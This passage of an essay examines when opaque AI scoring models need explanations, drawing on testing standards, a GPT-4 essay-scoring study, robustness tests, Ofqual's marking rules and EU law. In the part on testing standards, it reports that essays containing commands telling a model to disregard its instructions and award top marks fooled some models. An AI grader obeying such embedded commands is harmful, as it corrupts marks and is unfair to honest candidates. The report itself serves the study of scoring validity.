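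London could reply that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care, and that nobody had validated the model for the second task. That is correct, but someone has to notice the difference, and here people did so by reading the rules. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. Her argument applies less to a letter, which isn't already divided into variables.

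Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argued that even when a computer simulation is too complex for anyone to follow step by step, we can trust its results if the method reliably produces correct ones. They judged reliability by verification and validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Verification doesn't carry over well to language models, because it checks that a program correctly solves the intended equations, and nobody wrote down equations for coherence. A model's record is also short if its developer replaces it every few months.

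Reliability also depends on which cases are counted. If the scorer does worse on letters by people who learned the language as adults, and Maria is one of them, the office will still be tempted to quote the reliability figure for all letters.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks when an opaque model can help scientists understand something. Sullivan compares two opaque networks, one that classifies photographs of skin lesions and one that was supposed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, but there is little evidence to connect facial features with sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that uncertainty about this link between the model and its target is what limits understanding. Räz and Beisbart objected in *The Importance of Understanding Deep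 Learning* (2022) that people who don't understand the network itself can't get much of an explanation from it.

Sullivan was writing about science, but the idea of a link also helps with decisions. An essay's coherence is obviously connected to a grade in essay writing, while a letter's coherence is much more weakly connected to whether its writer will finish a bricklaying course. Discovering how the model works internally would not strengthen that weaker connection.

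### What Maria could do with a reason

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the case for giving people reasons on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how decisions about them work so that they can act in their own interests beforehand and challenge mistakes afterwards. An accuracy figure is little use for either. Suppose the second page of Maria's letter got lost in the upload. If the office tells her that the letter breaks off mid-sentence, she can send the missing page. Knowing only that the system is right 99% of the time wouldn't show her that there was a mistake in her case.

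People who put accuracy first can answer that a model's written reasons may be false, since they need not have affected its score. A convincing false reason could be worse than none, because Maria might use her appeal to correct a fault that didn't affect her score.

This objection applies to reasons for the score, but Maria may care more about reasons for the refusal. Explaining why the model returned 0.4 would require knowing what in the letter led to that number. To justify the refusal, the office has to name a fair criterion and point to evidence that Maria didn't meet it, which a second reader could do from the letter alone, without knowing anything about the model. If the office based every refusal on such a reading, the score would only determine which letters got a closer look, and its use would be much easier to defend.

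### What testing bodies ask for

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* offer little guidance on language models. Casabianca and colleagues point out that the 2014 edition addresses automated scoring in only three places, because it was written when the technology was just becoming common. Casabianca and colleagues, who worked at the testing organisation ETS, therefore drew up their own list of the evidence needed for different ways of scoring written and spoken answers. The table gives some of the main differences.

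| Evidence about | Human raters | Program with designed features | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the rubric | Training materials, annotated examples, a qualifying test | A documented link between each feature and the rubric | Reasons for choosing the model, the prompt and any further training |
| Consistency | Agreement between raters, accuracy on pre-scored answers | Agreement with human ratings | The same, plus repeated scoring of the same answers over time |
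| Process | Raters thinking aloud | Experts' review of features, weights and scored answers | Experts' review of scored answers and of the model's written reasons |
| Fairness | Agreement within each group of test takers | The same, plus whether features work differently across groups | Comparison with human ratings by group, plus known biases of the model and its training data |

Generative AI needs the most evidence, mainly because a language model's score isn't a prediction of any human rating when someone simply prompts the model with a rubric. Developers train older programs such as e-rater to predict human ratings, so evidence that those ratings are valid also partly supports the programs' scores. The prompted model's scores lack that support. The user may also know little about the model's training data, and the scores may change from one occasion to the next.

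Test takers can also try to cheat in a new way, by writing commands to the model in their answers. Casabianca and colleagues tested models with an answer that told them to disregard their instructions and award the highest score. It worked on some models but not others.

They then tried to complete their own list for GPT-4, using essays from three tests: the GRE for graduate admissions, the Praxis for future teachers and the TOEFL for learners of English. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

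$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of essays that get score *i* from one scorer and *j* from the other, and *E* is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Squaring the difference between *i* and *j* makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one.

| Test | GPT-4 and human rating | e-rater and human rating |
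|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was one point too high for essays that people had rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point too low for those rated 6. Content experts judged its written reasons accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed. The researchers lacked evidence for many entries on the list. For example, they had not repeated the scoring at different times, and they had too few essays to compare groups of test takers. They concluded that the evidence was too weak for GPT-4's scores to count in these tests unless a program or a person also scored the essays.

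This version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so its agreement figures are weak evidence about current models. On 123 TOEFL essays, two human ratings correlated at 0.70, while GPT-4's scores correlated with the second rating at 0.79. If predicting that rating were all that mattered, GPT-4 would have been preferable to the first human rater. Casabianca and colleagues did not accept this as sufficient, because it doesn't show that the scores agreed for appropriate reasons, and they still wanted a person to evaluate them.

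### Ten typos and a failed essay

Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, turned the general standards into a set of tests that anyone can run without access to the model's inner workings. The two halves of an essay should get similar scores. A few typos should hardly change the score, but many should lower it. The scores should agree with human ratings, and equally well for different groups. They also discuss tools that estimate how much each word contributed to a score, but didn't use them because it isn't clear how single words should affect the quality of a whole essay.

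They tried the tests on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained on 7,783 school essays to classify essays as good or poor. The halves agreed well, with a consistency of 0.91 on new essays after an adjustment for their shorter length. To test robustness, they inserted ten random letters into each essay and compared the model's verdicts before and after. Yule's *Q*, a measure of association for yes-or-no results, was above 0.99, and they describe the model as robust.

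The individual verdicts look less reassuring. Of the new essays that the model had called good, 14% became poor once they contained ten stray letters. *Q* hides this because of how it is calculated. If *a* is the share of essays that stay poor, *d* the share that stay good, and *b* and *c* the shares that improve and get worse, then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

Almost no essays improved when the researchers added typos, so *b* was close to zero and *Q* was close to 1 no matter how many essays got worse. With fifty typos, 36% of the good essays became poor, but *Q* was still above 0.99. The share of verdicts that change, not *Q*, is what matters for a student who just passed.

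The fairness test also showed that the model's errors varied by essay topic. On one of the eight topics, the model rated as good half of the essays that human raters had rated as poor. On another, it did so for only about 7%. Debelak and Ziegler present these results as an illustration, since the data contain no information about the students' sex, language or background. An exam board would need that information to say that the scores were fair to different groups of students.

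### England's rule on AI markers

In September 2023, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told exam boards and other awarding organisations that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it considers the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency unacceptable. The ban doesn't apply to programs whose marking rules were set by human experts and that can't adapt beyond those rules, because Ofqual doesn't count them as AI.

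Better evidence could resolve the worry about inaccuracy, and Ofqual leaves that possibility open by asking for more. But no level of accuracy would satisfy the requirement for human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Even a perfect AI marker would not meet this definition, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could be the sole marker.

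Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026. Its announcement, which appears in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says that the regulatory approach "remains the same". (BATOD is an association of teachers of deaf children.)

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January, Williamson (2026) accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but finds no general case for its validity in high-stakes qualifications. Evidence of validity has to come from the particular qualification, with its own students and types of question, and agreement with human marks is not enough. The amount of evidence needed rises with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the result, so an AI that only checks human marking needs less than one that marks alone.

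According to Williamson, whether a mark rests on relevant features is "unknown" for every system based on a neural network and is something to investigate. This demands less than a full understanding of the system, and an exam board could do much of it by changing essays and rescoring them. Williamson also warns that tools that highlight the words behind a score can produce misleading explanations.

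The industry's reply, the e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, concentrates on results. It points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, and asks whether AI can make marking more accurate and consistent as part of existing checks. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with a checked benchmark more than 91% of the time, while answers marked with low confidence went to a person.

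Comparing disagreement rates is fair, but the percentage alone isn't enough to decide whether to use the scores. With 20,000 answers, 9% disagreement would mean 1,800 different marks, and it matters how large the differences are and whose answers they affect. Sending doubtful answers to a person works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an awarding organisation, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and requires them to review what the AI produces. The AI saves little time if assessors read every answer properly, but it is close to being the sole marker if they only glance at answers and accept its suggested marks. Williamson mentions other arrangements, such as a person re-marking only some answers or monitoring the overall statistics, and leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

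Ofqual takes a similar position on software meant to detect AI-written coursework. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, Ofqual advised awarding organisations in April 2026 to treat the results of such tools as evidence and not let them decide a case alone, because the tools produce both false alarms and misses.

### Explanation and human review in EU law

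EU law focuses on how a decision affects the person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

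An organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee give final approval. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An outside company that scored letters for Maria's employment office might be in the same position.

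Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer had a right to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

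That suggestion matters for opaque models because one can find out how a change affects the result without looking inside the model. The employment office could put Maria's paragraphs in a different order, score the letter again and report that the score rose to 0.55. It is less clear whether this would satisfy a court. A credit check uses a limited number of facts, such as income, but a letter can be changed in endless ways, and the office could easily miss the change that mattered. Reordering the paragraphs might also change other things about the letter.

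The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to explanation for certain high-risk uses, which include grading students and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't have to describe the model's computation. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much and override it. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements.

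Some uses of a score are banned however strong the evidence for its accuracy. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A call centre that scored the audio of its workers' diaries for anger would probably break the law, even if that score were more accurate than one based on typed transcripts. Scoring the transcripts would fall outside the ban, though other rules might apply.

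### One score, four uses

A coherence score of 0.4 could contribute to a research finding, prompt a medical check, determine a grade or lead to a refusal. Following Kane's approach, the table lists the inferences each use depends on and the evidence needed for each inference.

| Use | Inferences | Evidence needed | Is knowledge of the scoring process part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two teaching methods | A difference in average scores reflects a difference in how coherent readers find the texts | Readers' ratings of a random sample from each group | No, if researchers correct for the model's errors |
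| Prompting a clinician to look again | A fall in one patient's score reflects less coherent writing, which may be a sign of illness | Repeated texts from the same patients, later diagnoses, counts of false alarms and misses | Useful, but not required if the clinician examines the patient independently |
| Grading an exam | The score follows the mark scheme and would be similar for other essays by the student | Expert marks for this exam, results near grade boundaries and by group, attempts to cheat the system | Partly: the board must show that the criteria determine the marks |
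| Refusing a service | The letter predicts how the applicant would do, and refusal is a fair response | Outcomes for applicants with low scores, effects of wrong refusals, a working appeal | Yes, at least enough to give a true reason that the applicant can contest |

In the research study, nobody makes a decision about a person based on their score of 0.4, and the researchers can use the human ratings to correct the average scores. They would need to know more about how the model produces its scores only if they wanted to say which features of the writing had improved.

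The clinic does act on individuals, but mildly. Suppose it follows 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are developing dementia. An alert for falling coherence catches 40 of these and also goes off for 95 of the 950 others. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, or about 30%. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. If *p* is the chance that an alert is correct, *L* the harm of acting needlessly and *B* the harm of failing to act when it was necessary, then acting does less harm on average when

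$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless examination, the threshold for examining a patient is a 1/21 chance of illness, or about 5%, and the alert is well worth following. The clinic should still check what clinicians do when there is no alert. The alert missed ten ill patients, and a clinician who took the absence of an alert as a sign of health might examine them less carefully than before.

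Suppose the employment office has a score that is just as good at picking out applicants who would drop out of the course. If the office used it to refuse people, 95 of every 135 refusals would be wrong. If a wrong refusal is nine times as bad as a wasted place, the office should refuse someone only when the chance of dropping out is above 90%, but only about 30% of the people this score picks out would drop out. The accuracy view and the demand for reasons therefore both imply that the office should not use this score to refuse people. They would disagree if the score were right about 95% of the people it picked out. The accuracy view would then favour refusal, but Vredenburgh's argument would still apply, because people who were wrongly refused would still need a way to find that out.

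Exam boards have a reason to care how a model produces its scores, apart from explaining individual results. Students adapt to whatever gets marks. If a model partly rewards length, and good essays tend to be longer, its scores may agree well with examiners' marks in the first year. Once teachers notice, weak essays will get longer too, and the agreement will fall. Williamson lists this kind of gaming among the risks of AI marking. A board that checked for such shortcuts beforehand could expect its validation to hold for longer.

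The exam board can check any score by having an examiner mark the essay again, but the employment office can't observe how Maria would have done on a course she never attended. If the office admits only people with high scores, it will never learn whether those with low scores would have finished. To find out, it would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores, preferably at random, and record whether they finish.

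It would also need someone with the time and authority to overturn a refusal. That person should read Maria's letter before seeing the 0.4, since someone who knows the score may look for faults that justify it. If the reader finds the letter perfectly clear, the office has evidence that its scorer may be unreliable, as well as evidence about Maria.
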